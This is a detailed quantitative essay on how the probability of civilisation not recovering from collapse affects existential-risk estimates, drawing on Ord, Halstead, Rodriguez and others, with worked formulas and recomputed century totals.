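The persistence of carbon dioxide is a good reason to think that q is higher for climate change than for nuclear war. The soot from a nuclear war would clear within years, but carbon dioxide concentrations take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless people remove the gas. Survivors of a climate-driven collapse would have to rebuild in much the same climate that had brought down the previous civilisation.

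Halstead described an extreme case. Some models suggest that if carbon dioxide passed 1,200 parts per million, compared with about 415 when he wrote, changes in cloud cover could add 8°C of warming within years or decades, on top of the 5°C that would already have happened. He thought hundreds of millions of people might die and that the heat would last for millennia. The heat would also make recovery much harder after a collapse from another cause, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. In a table like Ord's, that higher q would belong in the rows for those hazards. Halstead found it difficult to construct a plausible scenario in which concentrations rose that high.

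Because worse warming could raise both c and q, a single average value of q can mislead. The formula can treat different levels of warming separately:

r = e + (c₁ × q₁) + (c₂ × q₂)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that moderate warming has a 0.3% chance of causing a collapse, with a 5% chance of non-recovery, and that extreme warming has a 0.1% chance of causing one, with a 40% chance of non-recovery. The collapse part of the risk is 0.015% + 0.04% = 0.055%. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from extreme warming, which accounts for only a quarter of the collapses. If new evidence halves the chance of a collapse from extreme warming, total c falls by an eighth, from 0.4% to 0.35%. The collapse part of the risk falls by more than a third, to 0.035%, because the average q also drops, from about 14% to 10%.

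### What has changed since 2020

Evidence of roughly this kind has arrived since the book came out. In *The Precipice Revisited*, his early 2024 talk, Ord said that climate risk had gone down. He gave two reasons. First, many of the direst predictions assume a worst-case emissions pathway, RCP8.5, that the world is clearly not on. Second, scientists have narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. When he wrote the book, the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C and left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value. Its latest assessment gives 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance that the true value is below 5°C.

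Much of the existential risk had come from the possibility of extreme warming, so both changes lower c. They should also lower the average q, for the reason in the example above. Ord gave no new number, saying that none of his rounded estimates had changed enough to warrant one.

Ord then partly withdrew the conclusion. A reader pointed out that the IPCC now expects serious damage at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, and Ord agreed that this looked like a serious change for the worse. He was also increasingly worried by the recent run of exceptionally hot months, and decided that "mixed" might be a better summary. The reader still expected the fall in projected warming to matter more. That seems right for existential risk, which depends heavily on the extremes, but more damage per degree still raises the chance of collapse at any given temperature.

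### A much lower estimate

Halstead built several models of direct extinction from climate change and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect existential risk was also about 1 in 100,000. Together these come to 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%, a fiftieth of Ord's figure. By "indirect" he mainly meant that warming might damage farming, set off civil conflict and so help start a war between major powers. His two numbers therefore do not correspond to e and c × q.

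Fossil fuel supplies explain part of the gap. Ord cited a projection of 9–13°C of warming by 2300 if people burned 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Halstead argued that people could recover only 1,000–3,000 billion tonnes. Burning all of it would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C, and he thought even burning that much was hard to make plausible. He also considered it very unlikely that damage to ecosystems would bring down world agriculture.

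Ord and Halstead disagree much more about e and c than about q. In the split where most of the risk comes from collapse, setting q to zero still leaves a risk of 0.01%, five times Halstead's total. Even if Ord's whole figure came from a 1% chance of collapse, q would have to be 0.2% to match Halstead's total. Halstead's case doesn't depend on recovery being that certain, and he stressed that extreme warming would make recovery harder.

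Halstead's treatment of the moist greenhouse is a weak point in his estimate of e. One commenter objected that he had used 67°C, the average temperature at which such a climate might settle, as the threshold for entering it. In some models, the change could become unavoidable after about 10°C of warming and finish within 4 to 40 years, fast enough to count as direct extinction. Halstead agreed that the passage needed revising but still thought Ord's figure was too high.

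### The case for expecting worse

Other researchers think low estimates like this one are too confident. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp recalled that a 1988 conference in Toronto had ranked climate risks "second only to a global nuclear war", and asked whether they could be as calamitous or even worse. *Climate Endgame* (2022), with Kemp as lead author, argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the chance that warming could lead to worldwide collapse or eventual extinction.

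Most of that argument concerns c. Warming might contribute to war, disease and food shortages at the same time, and the combination could be worse than any of them alone. Economic models that leave out war and mass migration can't show that a collapse involving them is unlikely. Halstead acknowledged that the models he relied on omit conflict and tipping points, and he estimated the risk of war separately. But he said that many of the inputs to that estimate had almost no literature behind them, and that he could push the result up to about 1 in 1,000, Ord's figure.

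*Climate Endgame* also argues that warming could affect q by damaging humanity's ability to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Halstead agrees that extreme warming could do this, so the dispute is mainly over how likely such warming is.

Estimates of deaths do little to settle either term. Richards and colleagues calculated in 2023 that 8–12°C or more of warming by 2100 could starve about 6 billion people, assuming that the area of cropland didn't change. That would be the worst disaster in history, but billions of people might still be alive afterwards, and the number of deaths alone wouldn't determine whether they kept or rebuilt an industrial economy.

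Kemp's argument is a good reason not to treat Halstead's 1 in 50,000 as a ceiling, but a weaker reason to keep Ord's 1 in 1,000, because a neglected risk is uncertain but not necessarily high. Weighting Ord's figure at 10% and Halstead's at 90% gives about 0.012%, or 1 in 8,500. Most of that still comes from Ord's figure, so its missing split still matters. If Ord's figure is mostly unrecovered collapse and Halstead's stays fixed, the weighted estimate is about 1 in 27,000 at q = 0.01 and 1 in 2,100 at q = 0.5.

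## Choosing a range for the chance of non-recovery

Raising q from 1% to 50% multiplied Ord's nuclear figure by about 5.5 and the weighted climate estimate by about 13. Published values of q cover an even wider range, from 0.01% to more than 50%. Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions, so we need to settle the definitions before choosing a number.

### Recovery from what, to what, by when

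Anyone estimating the chance of recovery has to specify the disaster people would be recovering from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation, but sets no numerical threshold. It also requires assessments of recovery after a collapse to state that starting condition.

The chance of non-recovery depends partly on how many people survive the disaster. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) thought extinction within a generation "exceedingly unlikely" if a catastrophe killed 50% of people and left about 4 billion survivors, "very unlikely" if it killed 90% and left about 800 million, and "fairly unlikely" if it killed 99.99% and left about 800,000. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere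 between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

She defined a collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems failing at once for more than six months. A world that restarted its power stations after a year would meet that definition, and its q would be close to zero. Someone who takes "collapse" to mean that only scattered foragers remain will give a much higher q.

The chance of non-recovery depends just as much on what counts as recovery. Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, so survivors in a mild climate would probably develop it again. Industrialisation has happened only once, which suggests it would be harder to repeat. Regaining today's prospects would be harder still, because a rebuilt civilisation would also have to survive its own nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

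*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues that this last standard is the one that counts. The essay treats self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems as the secure end state, and allows for several collapses on the way. A simplified version of the idea, which is not the essay's own formula, is

q = 1 − g × h

where g is the chance that survivors regain today's technology and h is how good their prospects would then be, relative to ours now. If g is 0.9 and a rebuilt civilisation would have the same prospects as ours, q is 0.1. If its prospects would be half as good, q is 0.55. If people had learned caution and their prospects were 10% better, q would be only 0.01.

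Further collapses raise q only if each one leaves the next civilisation worse off, for example with less coal left. In the essay's simplest model, every civilisation has the same chances at the same stage of development. Later collapses then reduce our prospects and those of a rebuilt civilisation in the same proportion, so h stays at 1.

Changing the deadline for recovery can move q even further. Suppose survivors have the same chance of rebuilding industry every year and would take 3,300 years on average. If we ignore the small chance that they die out first, q varies with the deadline as follows.

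| Deadline for recovery | Chance that survivors have not recovered |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 97% |
| 1,000 years | 74% |
| 10,000 years | 5% |
| No deadline | close to 0% |

An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so only the last row can provide a value for q. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. Survey estimates of the chance of recovery within a century are therefore unsuitable for calculating r = e + c × q.

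To match the collapse probability used so far, q must be the chance of non-recovery after the worldwide loss of industrial civilisation, with no time limit on recovery. Recovery means returning to roughly today's level of technology with a real chance of a good future. A rebuilt civilisation with somewhat worse prospects is a partial loss and needs separate treatment.

### What the published estimates measure

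Rodriguez expected humanity to survive mainly because the survivors would live in many separate places. She put the minimum population with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth at 100–1,000 people. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%. If each group has a 90% chance of dying out, which she considered the highest reasonable value, the chance that they all die out falls to about 1 in 5,000.

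This result depends mostly on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A severe nuclear winter would affect every group, and she accepted that any such correlation would make her calculation too optimistic. If there were a 5% chance of an event that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. She was also more worried about survivors crowded into one small habitable area, where a single disaster could reach them all.

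These results cover only part of q, because they concern extinction within a generation and leave out the possibility that survivors live on for thousands of years without rebuilding. Rodriguez studied that outcome in a companion draft on technological stagnation, written in 2019 and 2020 and released in 2022 with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

The draft starts from a pessimistic case in which people have lost both industry and farming. Rodriguez guessed that a farming society would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialise, or 90,000 years if Britain had been very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then estimated how much faster people would recover the second time with the help of books, scrap metal and surviving customs. Multiplying the effects of these advantages gave a speed-up of 3 to 90 times. Her best guess for the time to recover was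 100–3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000–33,000 years.

During that time, an asteroid or a volcanic eruption might kill everyone. Her results fit a simple formula for a race between recovery and natural extinction:

q = T / (T + L)

where T is the average time to recovery and L is the average time until natural extinction. The formula is a reconstruction from her numbers. If T is 3,300 years and L is 870,000 years, q is about 0.4%. The table restates her recovery percentages as chances of non-recovery.

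| Time needed to industrialise again | Natural extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | Natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 years, the whole of human history so far | 95.5% | 26% |
| As long as the first time, after a quick return to farming | 42% | 1% |
| Best guess (100–3,700 years) | 1–19% | 0.01–0.4% |
| Pessimistic guess (1,000–33,000 years) | 7–68% | 0.1–3% |

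Her headline range of 97–99.99% for recovery comes from the lower two rows of the right-hand column, which uses an extinction rate based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The middle column uses an upper limit derived from *Homo sapiens* alone, and the researchers who calculated it thought the true rate was probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000, the slowest recovery in her pessimistic range would give a q of just over a quarter.

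Her speed-up factor is a weak point. She assumed that surviving institutions and values would by themselves make recovery 5–10 times faster, but called this very speculative. Without the speed-up, the top of her pessimistic range in the right-hand column rises from about 3% to 16%.

The formula has a larger gap, because it treats recovery as only a matter of time. There may be some chance, s, that an obstacle makes recovery impossible for as long as humans last. Then

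q = s + (1 − s) × T / (T + L)

If s is 5% and the race contributes 0.4%, q is about 5.4%. Anyone who thinks recovery would be fairly quick but still puts q at 5% or more must be worried mainly about permanent obstacles.

Rodriguez herself became less optimistic about recovery. In Wiblin and Harris's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (November 2021), she expected recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most. When she released the draft in 2022, she wrote that stagnation seemed somewhat more likely to her than when she was working on it. Her biggest reason was that extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and could last for hundreds of thousands of years. She didn't give a new number, so her published 97–99.99% is more optimistic than her later view.

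An EA Forum user recalled that the philosopher Will MacAskill's quick estimate in *What We Owe the Future* was a 95% chance of recovery with coal and 90% without, which would make q 5% or 10%. If that recollection is right, MacAskill thought that running out of accessible coal would double the risk of non-recovery. The researcher Haydn Belfield said that his own book chapter found both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely. He was commenting on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Happier World's video summary of the relevant chapter of MacAskill's book.

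MacAskill's 90% without coal matches the 90% that Ord assumed for nuclear war. The two estimates shouldn't count as independent, because they come from a small community in which people knew one another's work. MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her project, and her draft cites Ord. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes how one prominent person's guess can become the number that everyone else adjusts from, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

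A calculator based on the models in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* gives a much higher figure. One of its outputs puts the loss from falling to a preindustrial state at 0.56 of the loss from extinction. If humanity's present chance of reaching the stars were 50%, the fall would reduce it to 22%. The chance of never reaching them would then be 78%, which is higher than the relative loss of 56% because it includes the chance of failure that existed before the fall. Users enter their own probabilities, so 0.56 reflects one set of guesses.

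A loss of 0.56 is also compatible with Ord's 90%, since setting g to 0.9 makes h about 0.49. Someone could think that survivors would very probably rebuild industry and still get this result if they expected the rebuilt civilisation to have about half our chance of lasting success. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, was also uncertain about the existential risk facing a recovered civilisation.

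Grilo's estimate is only 0.05%, even after human extinction, because he counted the evolution of another intelligent species as recovery. He assumed that this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since the last mass extinction, and that a billion years would be available for it. The chance of non-recovery is then e^(−1,000/132), or about 0.05%. He thought the chance would be even lower after milder disasters.

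A critic replied that Earth may stay habitable for intelligent life for only another 100–500 million years, and that human intelligence may have been an evolutionary accident. Grilo's formula gives 2.3% for 500 million years and 47% for 100 million. In any case, a successor species doesn't count as recovery under the definition used here.

Papers from 2026 have added more to the definitions and mechanisms than to the numerical estimates. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, with separate parameters for the extent of recovery and the delay. It argues that people can improve both by preserving essential knowledge and seeds. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway already holds more than a million samples. On this view, q depends partly on policy, so an estimate made today could become too high if people add to such stores, or too low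 if they neglect them.

| Estimate | Starting point | What counts as recovery | Chance of non-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez, on extinction | 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people dead | Avoiding extinction for about a generation | "Exceedingly", "very" or "fairly" unlikely |
| Rodriguez, on stagnation | Loss of industry and farming | A second industrial revolution | 0.01–3%, later judged too low |
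| MacAskill, as recalled | Collapse of civilisation | Recovery of civilisation | 5% with coal, 10% without |
| Ord | Collapse | Recovery | 10% |
| Calculator output | Fall to a preindustrial state | Becoming interstellar | 56%, as a relative loss |
| Grilo | Extinction of humans | Another intelligent species | 0.05% |

### Reasons for low and high values

The case for a low q is that survivors would have many separate chances, plenty of time and a head start. One or two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Others could learn it from books in some of the world's 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of which are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. A single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, so Rodriguez expected enough accessible fuel for at least one more industrial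 revolution. Population would recover quickly by historical standards. If it grew at 2.2% a year, as it did in the 1960s, it would return to today's level about a century after the loss of 90% of people, and a little over four centuries after the loss of 99.99%.

The case for a high q begins with doubt about whether a second industrial revolution would happen. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery but did not industrialise, and historians disagree about whether Britain needed an unusual combination of circumstances to do so. Survivors would also have less coal near the surface. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, has said that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. Having an example to copy doesn't guarantee success either. People mostly lost the ability to build in concrete for well over a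 thousand years, even though Roman concrete buildings still stood. Small populations lose skills especially easily because they have fewer pupils who surpass their teachers. Lasting heat, radioactive contamination or persistent pathogens could also limit the technology people can sustain, and a hotter climate, unlike a local drought, would affect everyone.

The argument for a low q seems stronger for human survival, which requires only one successful group, than for the recovery of industry. Having many groups helps little if they all lack the same fuel or live in the same altered climate, and waiting doesn't restore coal on any useful timescale. So a q of a few per cent or more seems reasonable even for someone who finds Rodriguez convincing about survival.

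### Turning disagreement into one number

The formula r = e + c × q is linear in q, so if e and c are fixed, expected risk depends only on the mean of q, however spread out its possible values are.

Suppose that someone is 90% confident that q is 0.01 and gives a 10% chance to its being 0.5. The mean is

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059

The median chance of non-recovery is 0.01, since most of the probability is there. With the values derived from Ord's nuclear estimate, e = 0.05% and c = 0.5%, the mean gives an existential risk of about 0.08% (1 in 1,260), and the median gives 0.055% (1 in 1,800). The part of the risk that comes from collapse is almost six times as large with the mean as with the median.

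The mean is the correct input. In nine cases out of ten the risk is 0.055%, and in the tenth it is 0.3%, which averages to the same 0.08%. Using the median effectively ignores the pessimistic view because it is a minority view, even though it supplies 85% of the mean chance of non-recovery. Doubling the weight on that view to 20% would raise the mean chance to 0.108, while cutting the optimistic value from 0.01 to 0.001 would lower it only to about 0.051. Refining the optimistic estimate is therefore mostly a waste of time, and the weight on the pessimistic one deserves much more attention.

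This works only if beliefs about c and q are independent. Someone who suspects that modern societies are fragile will probably expect both more collapses and fewer recoveries. Suppose c is 0.2% under the optimistic view and 3.2% under the pessimistic view. The average c is still 0.5%, but the expected value of c × q is about 0.16%, more than five times the 0.03% obtained by multiplying the two averages. It is safer to calculate the risk separately under each view and average the results.

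Many forecasters prefer to combine several people's estimates with a geometric mean, which gives one high answer less influence than an arithmetic mean would. Grilo used a geometric mean for nuclear war. The method makes sense if each person is giving a noisy estimate of the same quantity and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors are plausible here because, as titotal notes, multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to produce estimates that spread over orders of magnitude.

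The wording of a question can also produce extreme answers. titotal cites an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute in which members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. An isolated forecast of 50% for q could likewise reflect the form of the question more than a considered view about coal or climate.

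Suppose the 90% and 10% stand for ten forecasters, nine of whom say 0.01 and one 0.5. The geometric mean of their probabilities is about 0.015. Many forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives about 0.016. Both are roughly a quarter of the arithmetic mean. But geometric averaging gives very low answers too much weight. If the tenth forecaster said one in a billion instead of 0.5, the geometric mean would fall to 0.002, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.009.

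The choice between geometric pooling and the mean depends on why estimates differ. If ten people have seen the same evidence and their estimates differ through noise, pooling those estimates geometrically is defensible. If one person thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is short of something essential for recovery, the rules of probability give the mean of 0.059, and there are no separate estimates to pool. In a discussion of the calculator, Grilo similarly accepted geometric methods for combining forecasts but took the mean of the final distribution as the best single estimate. Disagreement about q looks mostly like the second case, since people differ over whether particular obstacles exist.

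Neither average is meaningful when the estimates use different definitions. The geometric mean of Grilo's 0.05% and the calculator's 56% is about 1.7%, which looks plausible but doesn't correspond to either definition.

### A low, middle and high value

The values below are estimates of the chance of never recovering from a worldwide loss of industrial civilisation. They are judgements informed by the estimates above and don't form a confidence interval.

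| | Non-recovery probability (q) | What someone would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | Survivors rebuild within a few thousand years, and permanent obstacles are very unlikely |
| Middle | 0.1 | Recovery is likely, but fuel, climate or historical luck could prevent it |
| High | 0.5 | There is about an even chance that survivors lack something industry requires |

The low value lies within the headline range in Rodriguez's draft. Much smaller values, such as her 0.01%, rest on the assumption that nothing could permanently block recovery. Even a 1% chance of such an obstacle raises q to about 0.01, and going below that would require unusual confidence.

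The middle value, 0.1, is the best choice for someone who wants a single number. It matches Ord's assumption and MacAskill's estimate without coal, and a weighted average gives it some further support. Giving 60% weight to a q of 0.01, 30% to 0.1 and 10% to 0.5 produces a mean of 0.086, which rounds to 0.1. Those weights are a judgement too, but they show that someone can expect recovery to be almost certain and still need a value near 0.1 to calculate expected risk.

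The high end of the range is 0.5 because the pessimistic arguments are serious but unproven. This falls within Rodriguez's most pessimistic results and is close to the calculator's 0.56, though that figure also includes the worse prospects of a rebuilt civilisation. Ord mentioned people who put non-recovery at 90%. That estimate requires near certainty that some obstacle would stop every group of survivors for as long as humans exist, and the evidence on fuel and climate doesn't support that much confidence.

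Applying the same three values to every hazard is a simplification. A pandemic would leave roads, machines and libraries intact, which is a reason to choose a value below the middle one, while the persistence of extreme warming is a reason to choose a value above it. The published estimates are too rough to determine how large either adjustment should be.

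## Recomputing the century total

Ord's total of 1 in 6 includes some hazards for which recovery matters a great deal and others for which it may hardly matter. The calculations below, which are not Ord's, apply several values of q to his table to show how much of the total depends on recovery.

The calculation extends the split of his nuclear estimate to other rows. In that split, direct extinction supplies half of the published figure, and collapse is ten times as likely as direct extinction. For a row that Ord published as r₀,

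e = r₀ / 2

c = 5 × r₀

r = e + c × q = r₀ × (0.5 + 5q)

The multiplier in the last line rises from 0.5 when q is 0 to 5.5 when q is 1, and it equals 1 at Ord's q of 0.1.

### Splitting the smaller rows

Ord gave nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions as examples of the "many risks" he treated this way, but didn't list the others. The table below assumes that climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics were among them. The remaining rows keep their published values. Splitting asteroids and stellar explosions as well would change the total by less than 0.001 percentage points.

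| Row | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.05% | 0.055% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.05% | 0.055% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.55% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.05% | 0.055% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.55% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.005% | 0.0055% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.055% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.005% | 0.0055% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.055% |
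| Engineered pandemics (fixed) | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.33% |
| Unaligned AI (fixed) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (fixed) | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.33% |
| Other anthropogenic (fixed) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Asteroids and stellar explosions (fixed) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| **Century total** | **17.71%** | **17.73%** | **17.85%** | **18.37%** | **19.02%** |

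The steps for the q = 0.5 column are:

1. The multiplier is 0.5 + (5 × 0.5) = 3, so each 0.1% row becomes 0.3% and each 0.01% row becomes 0.03%.
2. The chance of avoiding all five of these catastrophes is 0.997³ × 0.9997² = 0.9904.
3. The chance of avoiding the fixed ones is 0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.9667 × 0.98 = 0.8242. Asteroids and stellar explosions are too rare to affect the fourth decimal place.
4. The chance of avoiding everything is 0.9904 × 0.8242 = 0.8163, which leaves a total risk of 18.37%.

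Changing the assumption from certain recovery to certain non-recovery makes each of the five rows 11 times larger, but raises the total by only 1.3 percentage points, from about 1 in 5.6 to 1 in 5.3. The sum of the five rows rises from 0.16% to 1.76%, while the fixed rows contribute more than 17% throughout.

The right baseline for these comparisons is 17.85%, which comes from combining Ord's published rows, rather than his rounded 1 in 6 (16.67%). The two differ by 1.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole effect of q. Comparing the 19.02% in the last column with 1 in 6 would roughly double the effect attributed to non-recovery.

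A total like this also gives an unrecovered collapse the same weight as extinction. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* defends this by arguing that a permanent collapse might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but either would be incalculably worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. Specific risks then differ only in probability, so it makes sense to combine them.

### Splitting engineered pandemics too

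Engineered pandemics have a published risk of 1 in 30, about ten times the other five rows put together. Ord didn't say how he divided this figure. Applying the nuclear split to it gives a 1.67% chance of direct extinction and a 16.7% chance of collapse, and makes the total far more sensitive to q.

The table below compares this split with a second one in which direct extinction accounts for nine-tenths of the published figure, so e is 3% and c is 3.3%. Both splits give Ord's 1 in 30 when q = 0.1. The five smaller rows vary with q as before.

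| Non-recovery probability (q) | Engineered pandemics, nuclear split | Century total | Engineered pandemics, mostly direct extinction | Century total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67% | 16.3% | 3% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.83% | 16.5% | 3.03% | 17.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.33% | 17.8% | 3.33% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 24.0% | 4.67% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 18.3% | 31.6% | 6.33% | 21.5% |

With the nuclear split, the total nearly doubles, from about 1 in 6 to almost 1 in 3, as the assumed chance of non-recovery goes from its lowest value to its highest. With the other split, it rises by about 4 percentage points.

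The nuclear split's value of e has some outside support. According to Aird's database, the median estimate from the 2008 conference on catastrophic risk was a 2% chance of human extinction before 2100 from the single biggest engineered pandemic, which is close to the 1.67% the split implies. But Fodor's estimate of 0.0002% is more than 8,000 times lower.

The value of c is harder to accept. A 16.7% chance that engineered pandemics destroy industry worldwide is as large as Ord's entire estimate of existential risk from all causes. If Ord expected recovery to be more likely after a pandemic than after a nuclear war, and had a q of 0.05 in mind, c would have to be 33% for collapse to supply half the risk. A reader who finds such a high chance of collapse implausible, but accepts the 1 in 30, has to attribute most of the risk to direct extinction. That favours something closer to the second split,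 and a total of around 20% at q = 0.5 instead of 24%.

### Why the size of c matters most

For a single hazard, differentiating r = e + c × q with respect to q gives

dr/dq = c

If q rises by 0.1, a hazard's existential risk rises by a tenth of c. The increase is 0.05 percentage points for nuclear war, where c is 0.5%, and 1.67 points for engineered pandemics under the nuclear split.

The century total rises by slightly less, because a catastrophe only adds to the total in futures where no other existential catastrophe happens:

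dR/dq = the sum, over all hazards, of c × (the chance of avoiding every other catastrophe)

At Ord's values, the chance of avoiding every risk other than nuclear war is about 82%, so adding 0.05 percentage points to the nuclear row raises the total by about 0.04 points. Adding 1.67 points to the engineered pandemics row raises it by about 1.4.

Another useful quantity is the share of a hazard's existential risk that depends on q:

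share = c × q / (e + c × q)

With the nuclear split, the share is 9% at q = 0.01, 50% at q = 0.1 and 83% at q = 0.5. A small percentage increase in q raises the hazard's risk by about that percentage multiplied by the share. At q = 0.1, raising q by 10%, to 0.11, raises the risk by about 5%.

A hazard with a high share can still matter little to the total. Supervolcanic eruptions have the same share as nuclear war, but their c is only 0.05%. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the supervolcano row but adds less than 0.02 points to the total. The share is useful to someone who studies supervolcanoes, but c is a better guide to whether improving the estimate of q would change the total.

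Disagreements about c can therefore change how much q matters. For "ecological catastrophe", the database lists an estimate of 0.5% from Pamlin and Armstrong, five times Ord's figure for other environmental damage. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird tentatively suspected that even Ord's figure was too high. Using Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate with the same split would raise that row's c from 0.5% to 2.5%. With engineered pandemics held fixed, the total would then run from 17.9% at q = 0 to 20.8% at q = 1, a range of 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.3.

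Other uncertainties are much larger. Ord's factor-of-3 margin on the AI row alone puts the total anywhere from 12% to 36%. The changes Ord described in his 2024 talk matter less, since doubling the nuclear row and halving the climate row would raise the total by only 0.04 percentage points.

### When every hazard shares the same q

The tables use one value of q for every hazard. This is partly realistic, because some obstacles to recovery, such as a shortage of accessible coal, would be the same after any collapse. If an estimate misjudges these obstacles, q will be wrong in the same direction for several hazards, so the errors won't cancel out.

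In the earlier example, someone gives a 90% chance to q being 0.01 and a 10% chance to it being 0.5. If a single q applies to all five smaller rows, there is a 10% chance that all five are at their high values, which makes the total 18.37%. If each hazard has its own independent q, the chance that all five are high is 1 in 100,000. The standard deviation of the total is about 1.8 times as large with a shared q as with independent ones.

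If engineered pandemics are also split in the same proportions as nuclear risk, using the same q for every row widens the distribution only about 1.1-fold compared with using independent values. One row then has a c of 16.7%, and the other five have a combined c of 1.6%, so errors in q can cancel only slightly even when the values are independent.

Whether all hazards share one q or each has its own has almost no effect on the expected total. With engineered pandemics split, it is 17.205% with a shared q and 17.210% with separate ones. An author therefore needs to consider this choice only when reporting a range. The 60%, 30% and 10% weights used earlier for the low, middle and high values give an expected total of 17.6%, close to the 17.8% at Ord's q of 0.1, even though the possible totals run from 16.5% to 24.0%.

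Different hazards probably share q only in part. Lasting heat, for example, would hinder recovery from a climate-driven collapse more than recovery from a supervolcanic eruption in a mild climate. A good model would give each hazard its own q but correlate the values. The width of the resulting range would fall between the two cases.

Hazards may also have common causes, which the formula for the total leaves out. Ord guessed that about a tenth of existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. Aird's database converts this to about 1.7 percentage points, more than the 1.3-point difference between the totals at the two extremes of q when engineered pandemics are held fixed. Such a war could raise e and c for several hazards at once. Survivors might also have to recover from more than one disaster, which would make q higher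 than for any of them alone.

### When worse disasters are harder to recover from

A single q can also mislead within one hazard, as the example of moderate and extreme warming showed. The same problem arises when a hazard's catastrophes have different death tolls.

The next table uses invented numbers for a hazard that has a 10% chance per century of killing at least a tenth of humanity. The milder band covers catastrophes that kill between 10% and 50% of people, and the severe band covers those that kill more. Some disasters in the milder band might not cause a collapse. Ord said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020 that the Black Death may have killed one in ten people worldwide, and it caused no collapse.

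| | Milder band | Severe band | Both bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe per century (w) | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that it causes a collapse (k) | 2% | 50% | 6.8% on average |
| Collapse probability (c = w × k) | 0.18% | 0.5% | 0.68% |
| Non-recovery probability (q) | 5% | 40% | 8.5% on average |
| Collapse part of the risk (c × q) | 0.009% | 0.2% | 0.209% |

The averages in the last column weight each band by how often the catastrophe happens. Multiplying these averages gives 10% × 6.8% × 8.5% = 0.058%. The correct figure, the sum of the two bands, is 0.209%, which is 3.6 times as large.

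The difference is the covariance between k and q, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

average of (k × q) = (average k × average q) + covariance of k and q

With these numbers, the average of k × q is 2.09%, the product of the averages is 0.578% and the covariance is 1.512%. If k and q were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the shortcut would work.

The mistake comes from averaging q over all catastrophes, nine-tenths of which are mild. By definition, q applies only after a collapse, and almost three-quarters of collapses come from the severe band. Averaged over collapses, q is 0.209% / 0.68% = 30.7%, and multiplying this by the total c of 0.68% gives the correct result of 0.209%. An author who has only one q should therefore base it on the typical collapse rather than the typical catastrophe.

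The mistake lowers the century total by only about 0.1 percentage points for a hazard of this size, but the effect is larger when c is large. If engineered pandemics are given the nuclear split and every other row keeps Ord's value, the total is 17.6% with q at 8.5% and 20.8% with q at 30.7%.

### The "unforeseen" and "other" rows

"Unforeseen anthropogenic risks" and "other anthropogenic risks" together contribute 5.3%, more than engineered pandemics do, and neither row can be split by outcome. The first covers hazards nobody has identified, so there is no way to know whether they would kill everyone, cause a collapse or do neither.

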